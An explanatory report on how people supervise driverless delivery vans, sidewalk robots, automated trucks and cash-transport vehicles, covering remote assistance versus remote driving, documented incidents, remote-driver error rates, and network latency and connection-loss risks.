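# Human supervision of autonomous cash-transport and delivery vehicles

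## Cash vans, delivery vehicles and the people who supervise them

Automated delivery vehicles are robots, vans and trucks that carry goods on public roads and sidewalks with no driver aboard. People still load and unload them, monitor them from control rooms, help them past obstacles and retrieve them when they break down. Cash vans use an older arrangement, in which a crew drives the van, guards the money and carries it to the door. Both kinds of vehicle need someone to be responsible for the driving and the load, and automation has so far gone much further with the driving.

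### Robots, vans and trucks

A sidewalk robot is a small delivery vehicle that travels among pedestrians at about walking pace. Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots weigh about 35 kg and have a top speed of 6 km/h, according to Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*, a Swedish article that draws on The Economist. Each can carry about three shopping bags up to three kilometres, according to *Lieferroboter trotzen Schnee, Eis und dem Fachkräftemangel* on the German site wallstreetONLINE.

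A driverless delivery van, also known in the trade as a robovan, is a vehicle without a driver's cab that carries goods on roads, usually at low urban speeds. Vans in the Chinese port of Qingdao can carry one tonne in six cubic metres of cargo space, reach 45 km/h and run 200 km on a charge, according to Xinhua's *Unmanned vehicle delivery expands across China*. Those in Dengkou, a thinly populated county in Inner Mongolia, can carry 800 kg, reach 40 km/h and run 180 km on a charge, according to Xinhua's *Unmanned wheels roll out farther and faster delivery network in China*.

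Automated trucks have no typical size and range from short-haul shuttles to motorway lorries. Some have an empty cab, and others have no cab. A fully loaded truck on an American interstate highway may weigh 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes), roughly a thousand times as much as a Starship robot, and it travels at motorway speed.

### How many there are

China has by far the most vans. The China Federation of Logistics & Purchasing, a trade body, put the national fleet at more than 55,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly double the figure of a year earlier. Its estimate appears in *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026), an Economic Daily article carried by the finance portal 中金在线. *中交协：中国无人配送车保有量一年翻三倍，九识市占率超53%*, published by the Securities Times (证券时报), reports a consistent count from a branch of the China Communications and Transportation Association, with 47,000 vans in the first quarter, up from some 10,000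 in 2024. Xinhua's much lower figure of just over 6,000 vans nationwide in mid-2025 is hard to believe, since one manufacturer, Neolix, had deployed more than 10,000 by that September.

Neolix and its rival Zelos, both Chinese, together supply about 90 per cent of the world market, according to a white paper by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, summarised by the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *沙利文：新石器、九识智能合计占全球Robovan市场约90%份额* (2026). Which company leads depends on what is counted. Frost & Sullivan gives Neolix 53 per cent of the vans delivered worldwide, while the transport association gives Zelos 53 per cent of the vans present in China, including those of the logistics firm Cainiao. Zhou Qing, a co-founder of Zelos, told the Economic Daily that his company's 30,000-odd vans account for less than one per cent of urban delivery.

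Nobody seems to publish a comparable van count for the United States or Europe. Neolix claimed more than 16,000 vans in 15 countries early in 2026, but the only foreign shipment it quantified was 300 vans for the United Arab Emirates. European trials are still tiny. The Brussels Times reported that two Neolix vans began a year-long pilot in Brussels on 30 November 2026, starting with a two-kilometre route between a depot near Midi station and the city centre. The organisers chose the route because it is narrow and full of pedestrians. The vans map the area for the first two weeks, then undergo several weeks of tests in traffic. The partners are Neolix, the Brussels logistics organisation STALEM and a mobility consultancy. The city wants to know whether such vans can help with waste collection as well as deliveries.

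Sidewalk robots are more evenly spread. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* reports a fleet of more than 3,000 at over 300 locations in eight countries, up from the 2,414 that Realtid gives for the end of 2025. The fleet operates on both sides of the Atlantic, and in June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would concentrate on grocery chains and hot food in the EU and the United States. Its American competitor Serve Robotics has 2,000 robots in 40 cities and 27 hospitals, according to its chief executive, Ali Kashani, in Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Nearly all of them must be in the United States, because Serve announced its first foreign market, Gold Coast in Australia, only a week before the call. The hospital robots presumably work in corridors, so Serve's sidewalk fleet is somewhat smaller than 2,000.

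The available count for trucks is older. The research firm GlobalData found 3,832 automated trucks in operation worldwide in July 2025, with 2,108 in China and about 1,700 elsewhere, according to AFPBB News' *中国の無人車、国内外で存在感*. The article discusses container trucks in ports and dump trucks in mines as well as motorway freight, so the total may well include many vehicles that never drive in public traffic.

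One American trial does put cab-less trucks on public roads. Knutsson (2026), a technology columnist writing for Fox News before the trial started, described a plan by the Swedish company Einride and the Ohio haulier EASE Logistics to run two electric trucks between EASE's warehouses in Marysville, Ohio, in the summer of 2026. The trucks were to use private ground and local public roads, as part of a state project that studies how automated trucking affects safety and freight operations. A remote operator was to monitor them and "intervene when needed", a phrase that could cover several quite different jobs.

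### A cash round

Cash-in-transit is the commercial transport of banknotes, coins and other valuables between vaults, banks, shops and cash machines. A round starts at a vault, where staff seal the money into bags or boxes and the crew signs for each one. The crew then makes several stops in an armoured van. At each stop, a crew member carries a container from the van to the premises (the "cross-pavement carry"), then either loads a cash machine or exchanges the delivery for the shop's takings and gets a receipt. Some crews use a banknote neutralisation system, a container that stains or destroys the notes if someone forces it open or takes it off its permitted route. In the evening the van returns to the vault, where staff check what came back against the records. These rounds still have crews, whose size and duties vary with national rules. Searches in English, Chinese and Russian turn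 up no driverless cash vehicle in regular service, so any judgement about automating these rounds has to rest on trials, robbery records and what crews do.

### What the vehicle does by itself

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, without a person ready to take over at the wheel. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of driving from a standard by SAE International, a body of vehicle engineers. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, noticing and reacting to whatever is on the road, and planning manoeuvres such as a lane change. It does not include choosing the destination or the order of the stops.

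SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the system drives but a person must be ready to take over when prompted, which rules it out for a van with nobody in it. SAE's term "automated driving system" includes Level 3, but a narrower sense that excludes it suits vehicles with nobody aboard. At Level 4 the system does all the driving and deals with its own failures, but only in the conditions it was designed for, a limit that Level 5 would remove. Starship, Serve, Neolix and Einride describe their vehicles as Level 4.

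Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated driving system is designed to work. One van's domain might include city streets at up to 45 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow. Level 4 describes who does the driving inside the domain, so a vehicle can qualify even if its domain is very small. A truck that can drive only between two warehouses in Marysville and one that can cross Ohio can both be Level 4 vehicles.

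An exception is a situation that the vehicle cannot resolve, or is not permitted to resolve, without a person. The software might not recognise that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. A lorry might block the lane when the only way round is over a solid line that the vehicle is not permitted to cross. When it cannot continue safely, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a stop, at the kerb if it can get there and in the lane if it cannot. Starship's robots have back-up systems to reach a safe place after a fault, according to Realtid, though they still sometimes get stuck in the street.

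### The jobs that people do

A remote operator is any person who supervises or helps a vehicle from elsewhere. The term covers three activities. Remote monitoring is watching the state of one or more vehicles and acting only if something goes wrong. Remote assistance is giving a vehicle information, permission or a suggested path while its own system keeps driving. Remote driving is steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from elsewhere in real time.

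Writers in the field use these terms loosely. A discussion paper at the United Nations used "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance, while other researchers use it for everything except driving, such as dispatching vehicles or talking to passengers. Shi and colleagues offer a sharper test, which divides the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. A person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers and actuators that turn the wheels.

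The equipment an operator uses does not determine whether they are assisting the vehicle or driving it remotely. In one example, the vehicle has stopped because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, and the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show that it could drive straight over. If the software treats this input as information about the shadow, then works out and executes its own movement, the operator has assisted. An operator could also use a mouse to drive a vehicle remotely.

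Remote assistance can still be dangerous. When an assistant tells the vehicle to ignore something it has detected, or sends it into an area it would not have entered, the vehicle may leave its operational design domain and no longer be reliably protected against collisions. Shi and colleagues say the assistant must then watch continuously until the vehicle is back within its limits. They do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation because, they argue, nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. The separate term is still useful for describing staffing, since a person can spend a whole shift watching a fleet and hardly ever act.

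Two further jobs must be done in person. An attendant stays aboard or beside an automated vehicle to make sure it runs safely. For example, an employee might walk behind a sidewalk robot during its first weeks in a new town. An escort travels with valuables to guard them and keep custody of them. Both might ride in the same van, with the attendant watching the road while the escort watches the doors and anyone standing near them.

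### One trip from loading to handover

At a ZTO Express sorting centre in Dengkou, workers load sacks of parcels into a van, and a courier named Yang Yelong sends it off with a few commands in a phone app, Xinhua reported. The automated driving system then drives the van to its next stop. Yang and his colleagues can follow its movement on the app, but this is a limited form of remote monitoring. It would probably show that a van had stopped but not the reason, such as a cyclist in its path.

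Xinhua's account describes no problems, so suppose that an unloading lorry blocks the lane. The van stops and sends a request and camera pictures to a control centre. A remote operator looks at the pictures and approves a path around the lorry, and the van checks the path and drives it. This is remote assistance, but it would be remote driving if the van could find no usable path and the operator steered it by video. If the connection failed halfway, the van would perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and someone might have to go out and move it.

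At the stop, the van sounds an alert, staff come out to unload, and one of them sends it on with the app. In Hai'an, a city in Jiangsu, staff can also order a van back if they find something missing. Sometimes customers unload their own orders. In Qingdao, a resident named Zhou Li scanned a code on the side of a van and took out her beer, sausage and roasted nuts, and the van drove off.

An autonomous delivery trip involves a loader, a dispatcher, perhaps a remote operator, and someone to unload the van. None of them drives unless the remote operator has to take over. None of them acts as a guard either, so between stops only a locked door and cameras protect the parcels.

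### What "driverless" leaves open

A vehicle is called "driverless" if nobody sits at the wheel, regardless of how many people watch it, how often they step in or who unloads it. Starship says its robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day at Level 4 "without active human supervision", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries*. The qualifier "active" matters because staff still step in. Starship's own figures, as relayed by Realtid, show staff interventions per kilometre falling by about 87 per cent, so some remain. Kashani likewise told Serve's investors that better autonomy was reducing the cost of the staff who support the robots, but he did not claim that it had eliminated those staff.

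Cost comparisons can mislead in the same way, because a courier also loads parcels, climbs stairs and hands parcels over. The article in 中金在线 compares the 7,000 to 9,000 yuan a month that a courier costs in a large Chinese city with about 2,500 yuan for a van, spreading the van's cost over three years. In the same article, Zhou Qing of Zelos acknowledges that a driverless van removes the driver's pay but adds a running cost for the automated driving service.

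Supervising a cash vehicle can mean supervising the driving or guarding the load. Supervising the driving means seeing that the vehicle hits nobody, obeys the traffic rules and does not block the street. Guarding the load means seeing that the goods reach the right person and that someone can account for them at every moment until then. These jobs can be separate, since an ordinary parcel van has a driver but no guard, and a driverless armoured van could carry two escorts in the back. Removing the driver therefore does not determine who guards the load, but if the driver was also the guard, the guarding must be reassigned.

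The two jobs can also conflict. A minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the kerb, keeps the risk of a collision low and usually works well for a van carrying groceries. But if a cash van stops at an unplanned place with nobody aboard, it may be easier to rob, and a thief can cause such a stop by standing in the road.

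## How a remote operator helps a vehicle that cannot proceed

A stopped parcel van is less likely to attract thieves than a stopped cash van, but someone still has to get it moving. Suppose a driverless delivery van has stopped behind a double-parked lorry in a narrow street. The van could pass on the left, but only by crossing a solid white line into the oncoming lane. A human driver would look ahead and go round, but the van needs a remote operator's help.

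### From the stop to the restart

Shi and colleagues describe a typical automated driving system as a chain of modules. A perception module detects the lorry in the camera and laser data, and a prediction module estimates where it will be a few seconds later. A behaviour planner chooses an action, such as waiting or overtaking. A path planner then looks for a collision-free route, and a trajectory planner sets the speed along it. Every module may have worked perfectly with the lorry, but the planned route past it breaks a traffic rule.

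Designers have to decide how long a stopped van should wait before it requests help. If the wait is too short, operators will spend their time on blockages that were about to clear, such as a lorry about to leave. If it is too long, traffic will queue behind the van. German law settles part of this. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the Road Traffic Act, a Level 4 vehicle must put itself in a "minimal risk condition", normally a standstill, whenever it could continue only by breaking the traffic code. It must also alert the "technical supervisor", the law's name for a remote operator, and send the information they need.

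That information would include video, the van's status and any proposal from the software, in this case a path over the line, past the lorry and back into the lane. The raw sensor data are too large to send, so software on board compresses them and the operator's workstation unpacks them.

The operator may not have looked at the van all day. They must work out where it is, which way it is facing and why it has stopped, using cameras that make distances hard to judge. They must also work out what the traffic around it is doing. The lorry ahead might be parked, or it might be the last vehicle in a queue for a red light, in which case overtaking it would be a bad mistake. Its driver might be in the cab and about to pull away. Someone could step out from behind it with a trolley, and a bus could come round the bend.

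Under the German rules, the supervisor can approve the manoeuvre the van proposed or suggest a different one. Waiting can also be sensible, for instance if the lorry driver is already closing the tailgate.

After the operator approves a manoeuvre, the van's software must still check it, and must reject it or stop again if going ahead might put someone at risk. This check is useful because the operator decided from pictures that are now a few seconds old. A cyclist who was out of sight when the operator clicked "approve" may have reached the lorry by the time the van pulls out.

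If the way is clear, the van passes the lorry, returns to its lane and carries on. The operator can watch it do so, though Shi and colleagues consider this optional as long as the van stays inside its operational design domain. The German rules also require that, before a vehicle leaves its minimal risk condition, the supervisor establish and document what triggered the manoeuvre and whether it was necessary.

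### Four forms of help

The operator in this example approved a path, but there are other ways to get the van past the lorry. The table lists four, from the least human control over the van's movement to the most. The last column, which follows Shi and colleagues, shows who has the practical task of avoiding a collision, though a court might still hold someone else liable for a crash.

| Form of help | What the operator supplies | What the van still does | Who avoids collisions |
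|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a classification | "That lorry is parked" | Chooses the action, path and speed, and drives | The van, within its operational design domain |
| Choosing among paths | Approval of one path that the van has proposed | Checks the path, sets the speed and drives | The van, within its operational design domain |
| Drawing a path | Points on a map or camera picture | Joins the points, checks the result, sets the speed and drives | The van, within its operational design domain |
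| Remote driving | Steering, braking and acceleration | Carries out the commands, perhaps with automatic braking as a backup | The operator |

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) lists the engineering names for the forms of assistance. Confirming a classification falls under "perception modification", choosing a path falls under "collaborative path planning", and drawing a path is "waypoint guidance". The list also includes "trajectory guidance", in which the operator sets the speed as well as the path. This is close to remote driving, and by Shi and colleagues' test it counts as assistance only if the van's planning software can still check and change the trajectory.

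Software can assist a remote driver. The van may draw a recommended path on the operator's screen, though Shi and colleagues still class following that path by hand as driving. Software can also compare the operator's commands with safety goals and override them if they would cause a collision, which Hans and Walter call "shared control". The remote driver still has to watch the road continuously and cannot rely on the software to catch every mistake.

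Shi and colleagues also distinguish remote driving for a whole trip from "event-based" remote driving, where a person takes over for one difficult stretch and then hands the driving back. A delivery van with a working automated driving system should need only event-based help. They also report a proposal to use the term "remote intervention" for commands that are neither assistance nor driving, such as starting a vehicle, ordering it to stop safely, or using its horn and lights. When a double-parked lorry blocks the vehicle, sounding the horn may work best.

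More human control does not necessarily mean more danger. A remote driver who steers past the lorry at walking pace knows that avoiding collisions is their job, whereas an operator who reclassifies an object with one click may assume that the van will avoid collisions by itself. That assumption is unsafe outside the van's operational design domain. If the designers did not allow for driving in the oncoming lane, crossing the solid line takes the van outside that domain, and the operator has to watch the whole manoeuvre and be ready to stop it.

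### Matching the help to the road

The American robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox have chosen remote assistance. Hans and Walter suspect that convenience explains much of this choice, because assistance fits easily into existing software and companies that build their own remote systems tend to choose the simpler option. Hans and Walter think developers should start from the operational design domain and work out which situations the vehicle cannot handle alone.

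One paper uses the example of a Level 4 articulated lorry that drives mainly on motorways between freight depots, with short stretches of ordinary road at each end. It divides the lorry's surroundings into six layers: the road, signs and signals, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and communications.

Remote driving works better than remote assistance when the difficulty lasts. If lane markings disappear for several miles, a remote driver can keep going, whereas an assistant can only solve one local problem at a time. Remote driving is also better at roadworks and accident scenes, because people are good at making sense of improvised signs and unusual traffic. Assistance is generally enough at a toll or weigh station, where the procedure is predictable and someone mainly has to understand what the staff want. In bad weather, a remote driver may be able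 to make out a half-hidden lane line, while an assistant is more useful for choosing another route. Assistance also works better over a weak connection. Neither method helps much when another road user does something sudden, because there is no time for a handover, so the automated driving system must deal with most such events by itself.

Hans and Walter offer an analysis without an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a Berlin remote-driving company. Much of their case against assistance assumes that an assistant can help only once the vehicle has stopped. Shi and colleagues' definition does not require this, and a van that detects the lorry from fifty metres away could request help while still moving. Hans and Walter's main argument for remote driving is that a person could take over a moving vehicle before it reaches the roadworks, without interrupting the trip, but they leave the question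 of when such a handover is safe to future research.

They also leave urban delivery to future research. An extra stop is less of a problem for a slow van than for a lorry on a motorway, and the double-parked lorry is a local obstacle that an operator can resolve with one good answer. Assistance looks sufficient there. The case for remote driving would be stronger on a kilometre of dug-up road with no markings.

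Fleet operators may want both remote monitoring and remote driving, or may have no choice. *CaiNiao Urban Robovan* (2025), by shengyang93, who worked on the project, describes several hundred vans that the logistics firm Cainiao runs in the Chinese city of Weifang. It describes local centres for remote monitoring and remote driving as part of the "entry ticket" to public roads, but gives no figures for how often the vans need either.

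### When the van sends no request

An operator who only answers requests can help only when the software detects a problem. If the software misclassifies wet concrete as road surface, that error will not trigger a stop or a request for help, and the operator will not learn of it.

In January 2026, videos that seemed to show driverless delivery vans driving dangerously spread on Chinese social media, X and Instagram. In *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans causing chaos on Chinese streets*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, Kundu describes vans ploughing through wet concrete, rolling over barriers, blocking traffic and hitting other vehicles. One van appeared to be speeding along a highway with a motorbike stuck in its wheel arch. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese outlet, described others that drove into floodwater until they floated, or kept driving after losing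 a wheel.

Very little of this is verified. Millions of people watched the clips, but Kundu says it is unclear when they were recorded, and neither article links a particular clip to a place or an operator. The Express Tribune's *Driverless delivery vans in China go viral for causing road chaos* quotes the same X post as Kundu, so it adds little confirmation. Kundu also writes that autonomous vehicles in China reach Level 2 at most, but Level 2 requires constant supervision by a human driver, which hardly fits vans with nobody aboard.

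The clips also do not show who or what decided to keep going, and no other public evidence seems to settle it. Some viewers claimed that the vans had correctly identified the obstacles and driven on anyway. If they are right, the fault was in the planning software or the rules for requesting remote help, and better cameras would not have prevented it. Alternatively, a remote operator could have approved the path into the concrete, or even steered the van there.

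An earlier case is much better documented. On 8 April 2025, a delivery van made by Zelos (Jiushi in Chinese), reportedly working for ZTO Express, was crossing a junction in Xianyang, Shaanxi province. *A delivery truck in Shaanxi province was unaware that it had dragged an electric scooter* (2025), a translated Chinese press report in the AI Incident Database, gives a timeline from the van's monitoring video. The van had just waited correctly for a red light and a pedestrian. At 9:11:41 it struck an electric scooter lying in the road after an earlier accident, and the scooter's front wheel jammed against the van's. Three seconds later the van detected a collision and slowed noticeably, but then it sped up again. It was still dragging the scooter at 9:13, when a passing vehicle came across it.

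Zelos said that the software had identified abnormal road conditions beforehand but needed to get better at judging the shape of a scooter on its side, and that the braking after the impact met its preset safety standards. If the van behaved as designed, the design seems to have let it hit something, slow down and drive on. A rule requiring the van to stop fully and request help after any unexplained contact would probably have prevented most of the dragging. Zelos added that someone stopped the van manually after the wheel fault was discovered, but it did not say who, or whether the van had requested help.

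The motorbike clip could come from the Xianyang footage, which would make it nine months old when it went viral, but nobody has confirmed the link.

Sidewalk robots can also fail without requesting help. On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three of its sensors had failed simultaneously, according to *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a news article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory. A robot that does not detect the glass cannot request help with it. Serve responded with an update that slows its robots near bus shelters. This is a sensible fix because the robot only needs to know that it is near a shelter.

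The other safeguard is for someone monitoring the vehicle to notice a problem and step in without being asked, which Shi and colleagues call "proactive" assistance. This could have worked in Xianyang, where the van dragged the scooter for more than a minute, but only if someone had been watching that van. That becomes less likely as each person monitors more vehicles.

### When the operator gives the wrong answer

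On 13 September 2022, police in Los Angeles taped off an area around Hollywood High School after a suspected shooting. A Serve robot on the sidewalk reached the tape. According to Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*, William Gude, who films police activity in the city, said the robot kept trying to manoeuvre around the tape until a cameraman lifted it. IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* (2022) describes the robot as waiting at the corner. Both articles say the robot then rolled under the tape and through the crime scene, and Gizmodo adds that it passed a group of officers.

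After one of its robots crossed barrier tape, Serve told Gizmodo that the robot's supervisor "believed they were being waved through". The company said its robots should reroute and never cross such tape, and it called the crossing human error. A TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database also attributes the crossing to a remote operator, not the self-driving system.

When a cameraman lifted the tape, the operator apparently took this as permission to proceed. It may be hard to tell a cameraman from a police officer on a screen. If the vehicle checked only for collisions, it could not have caught the mistake, because the path was physically clear. A robot would need a separate rule about tape that an operator could not override.

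The vehicle's check and the remote operator can also fail for the same reason. On 24 March 2026, two days after the Serve crash, a Coco Robotics robot hit another Chicago bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's repost, Carl Hansen of Coco explains that dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect. A remote operator then decided to go through the shelter to get around one of its posts. The operator would have been looking through the robot's cameras, and so would also have had a poor view of the glass. Coco has since told its operators that robots must never go through bus shelters, even if the way looks clear.

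Mistakes can also be much more ordinary. The day after the Xianyang incident, another Zelos van ran into the back of a parked SUV "while under manual control", according to Carscoops, although it may not have been controlled remotely.

### How often remote drivers need correcting

Incidents that reach the news are a poor guide to how often people make mistakes. Some of the few figures from public roads come from Las Vegas, where Vay trains people to drive cars remotely. Jürgen Adamy, an engineer at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Hans analysed this training in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) and *Learning from Disengagements* (2025). Both papers use the same 183 interventions, so they count as one source of evidence on how often people make mistakes.

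Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees remotely drove an electric Kia 14,292 km through city traffic. They sat at a workstation with three screens, pedals and a steering wheel that simulated some of the resistance of a real one. A safety driver in the car could take over by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel, and did so if the trainee broke a traffic rule, departed from an announced intention or created a potentially unsafe situation. Conditions were fairly easy, with daylight, no rain or snow, and speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or lower.

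Hans and Adamy counted only interventions that corrected a mistake by the remote driver, excluding those caused by technical faults or other people's bad driving. There were 183, or about one every 78 km. Hans and Adamy classified the cause of each by watching the video. In 69 cases, the trainee had failed to respond in time to another road user or an obstacle. In 41, the car was leaving its lane, usually to the left, and in 35 the trainee braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. Another 14 involved a light that changed to red as the car approached.

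Trainees with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the 35 cases of late braking. In 25 of those 27, the trainee had seen the sign or light and called it out, but misjudged the braking. Hans and Adamy suggest that the lack of physical feedback caused this, since a remote driver has to judge deceleration from a screen instead of feeling it.

About 61 per cent of the failures to respond to other road users or obstacles occurred below 6 mph (10 km/h), and two-thirds occurred at junctions. Cars also tended to leave their lane during slow turns. This matters for delivery vehicles because a van that needs help will often be driving slowly around an obstacle at a junction.

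Most of the mistakes were not close to causing a crash. Hans and Adamy graded each case by what had happened or would probably have happened without the safety driver. The largest class, with 104 cases, covered minor traffic violations and situations where other road users would have had to react, but not in an emergency. The two most serious cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. But the grades are judgements about events that the safety driver prevented, and Hans and Adamy accept that they cannot show how many would have become dangerous.

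The trainees seem to have improved quickly. Interventions per 100 km fell sharply over the first 400 km of experience and then levelled off. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience left their lane in a slow turn about once every 197 km, while those with 200 to 800 km did so about once every 5,080 km. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in who was driving. All 25 trainees contributed to the figures for the first 200 km, but only 18 drove between 200 and 500 km and only 16 went beyond that. If the weakest trainees left, the average would have improved even if nobody had learned anything.

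Hans and Adamy also looked for rough driving, including on trips with nobody in the car. Over 2,644 km, 20 drivers braked harder than 2.5 m/s² 558 times, or about once every 5 km. When drivers braked hard because they had started slowing late for a stop sign or red light, the car had nearly always been going faster than 12 mph (19 km/h). Of 19 Vay remote drivers surveyed, 11 named braking as a challenge, more than named anything else. Experienced drivers said they lifted off the accelerator early or used an on-screen marker to judge the stopping point.

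These rates may not apply directly to delivery fleets, because they come from one company's equipment, in one city, with one type of car, and one of the two researchers works for that company. The study also had no comparison group of new drivers driving an ordinary car with an equally watchful person beside them, so the figures cannot measure how much harder remote driving is.

The learning curve may be the most useful result, and it raises a problem for delivery fleets. Vay's trainees drove for whole sessions, whereas a remote operator who only rescues stuck vans might drive 200 metres at a time. At that rate, the operator would need 2,000 rescues to cover the 400 km over which most of the trainees' improvement occurred. Fleets that want competent remote drivers will probably have to give them practice in a simulator or in a car with a safety driver.

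## Slow connections and unsafe stops

Even a practised remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the vehicle responds slightly late. A camera on the van captures a picture, and an encoder compresses it to fit through a mobile connection. The network carries it to the control room, where a computer unpacks it and a screen displays it. The operator notices a hazard, decides what to do and presses the brake pedal. The command then crosses the network back to the van, which has kept moving throughout, and the van's controllers apply the brakes.

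### How far the van travels first

The distance a vehicle covers before a command takes effect is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

distance = speed × (transmission delay + human reaction time)

Suppose the equipment and the network add a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds, and the operator takes one second to react. A van at 40 km/h covers 11.1 metres a second, so it travels 14.4 metres before it begins to brake. In the same time, a robot at 15 km/h travels 5.4 metres, and a Starship robot at its top speed of 6 km/h travels 2.2 metres. If the van then brakes firmly, at 5 m/s², it needs another 12.3 metres to stop, for a total of nearly 27 metres.

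One second is a fairly optimistic reaction time. The engineering firm Exponent reviewed research on ordinary drivers for a crash investigation that the American robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead, but take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If the operator reacts in 1.5 seconds, the van travels 20 metres before it starts to brake, and if the operator takes three seconds, almost 37 metres. An operator who has to turn from one vehicle to another may well be even slower.

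### Measured delays

Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, measured the technical part of the delay in Modena, Italy. In the laboratory, they used an LED, a light sensor and a screen to time how long a picture took to get from camera to display. It usually took 0.15 to 0.16 seconds, and a typical 5G link would add about 0.02 seconds. The paper gives 0.10 to 0.15 seconds as the usual target for remote driving, so this equipment missed the target even without the network delay. The equipment included an inexpensive hobbyist camera, and better hardware could presumably reduce the delay.

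If the return command takes about 0.02 seconds too, the total is roughly 0.2 seconds, somewhat less than in the example above. Very little of this comes from the network. Removing the 5G delay in both directions would shorten the stopping distance of a van at 40 km/h by less than half a metre, while an operator reacting a quarter of a second sooner would shorten it by nearly three metres.

Cauchi and colleagues also drove laps of a test area at an average of 30 km/h, sending the same video over 5G and over a short-range radio link to receivers beside the road. The roadside link was faster for 96.7 per cent of the data packets they compared. (The formula in the paper gives the opposite sign, but this looks like a slip, because the roadside link is described as faster in the rest of the paper.) But the roadside link dropped out whenever the car left the receivers' range, while 5G worked along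 the whole route. The researchers recommend using both, and note that few people in Italy use 5G yet, so it might perform worse on a busier network.

These measurements describe equipment and cannot show how much the delay worsens a person's driving. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that remote operators cope better with a small, steady delay than with a changing one. This makes sense, because a driver can learn to brake a little early if the delay is always the same.

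### Why collision avoidance stays on board

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a van travelling at 40 km/h and the total delay is 1.3 seconds, the remote driver's braking begins when the van is less than six metres away, and the van hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. An onboard computer that responds within 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard would stop the van with four metres to spare. No plausible network improvement would close this gap, because most of it is human reaction time.

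The vehicle itself therefore has to avoid collisions, at least at normal traffic speeds. Remote assistance suits this better than remote driving, which leaves collision avoidance to the operator. Automatic emergency braking can act as a backup, but carmakers design it to reduce the harm from an imminent crash, and it does not always prevent one. The alternative is to drive slowly. At 10 km/h, the same remote driver could stop the van in about 4.4 metres, which is reasonable for creeping past a parked lorry.

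A fleet can also slow its vehicles when the connection gets worse, as some researchers have proposed. If the transmission delay rises from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, a van has to slow from 40 to about 32 km/h so that it still travels 14.4 metres before it starts to brake.

### When the connection drops

Slowing down does not help if the connection fails completely. Fleet operators cannot rule this out, because they control neither the phone masts nor the number of other people using them. Hans and Walter point out that gaps in coverage can split the area suitable for remote driving into isolated pieces, which they call "ODD-Islands".

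Many remote-driving systems brake to a standstill as soon as they lose their connection. This prevents the vehicle from driving on with nobody in control, but the driver behind may be unable to stop in time. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem from about 186,000 starting situations, taken from recordings of real traffic on a straight city road. In each simulation, the front vehicle lost its connection and braked while another vehicle followed it. They modelled the driver behind in two ways, with an adaptation of a standard model of how people follow other cars and with a simpler rule that the driver brakes fully after a fixed reaction time.

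Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill produced high collision rates. If two vehicles are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers while its driver reacts. At 40 km/h, with a one-second reaction, that is 11.1 metres, and city drivers often follow more closely. They also can't see that the vehicle in front has lost its connection, so they don't expect it to brake as they would for a red light or a child in the road.

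Brettin and colleagues note that their simulation does not estimate how often such crashes would happen on real roads. The simulated drivers could not swerve, and real drivers might learn to keep further back from remotely driven vehicles. But the simulation shows that crashes are plausible at the distances people actually keep, so an emergency stop cannot be assumed to be safe. The consequences could be severe if the vehicle behind is a heavy lorry. The danger is smaller for a van travelling at 10 km/h, since the driver behind would need a gap of less than three metres.

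Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but the vehicle also travels farther before it stops and could hit something ahead or drift out of its lane. One proposed solution is a "free corridor", the path the vehicle would follow if the connection failed. The operator sees this path on a screen and has to drive so that it stays clear. If the corridor is long, the operator may have to drive unreasonably slowly, and keeping it clear may be impossible in a street lined with parked cars. If it is short, the vehicle has to brake hard. In either case, someone could walk into the corridor after the connection has failed.

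A lost connection is also a security problem for a cash van, because a thief with a signal jammer could choose where it stops.

### A rule for where remote operators may help

An automated van's own system could take over when the connection fails, but the van probably asked for help because it had met something that system could not handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of roadworks outside an automated vehicle's operational design domain. The vehicle calls an operator and drives in with their help, but the connection fails halfway through. The operator can no longer stop the vehicle, so its own system has to make a safe stop in surroundings it was not designed for. The vehicle might hit a worker or brake so sharply that another vehicle runs into it.

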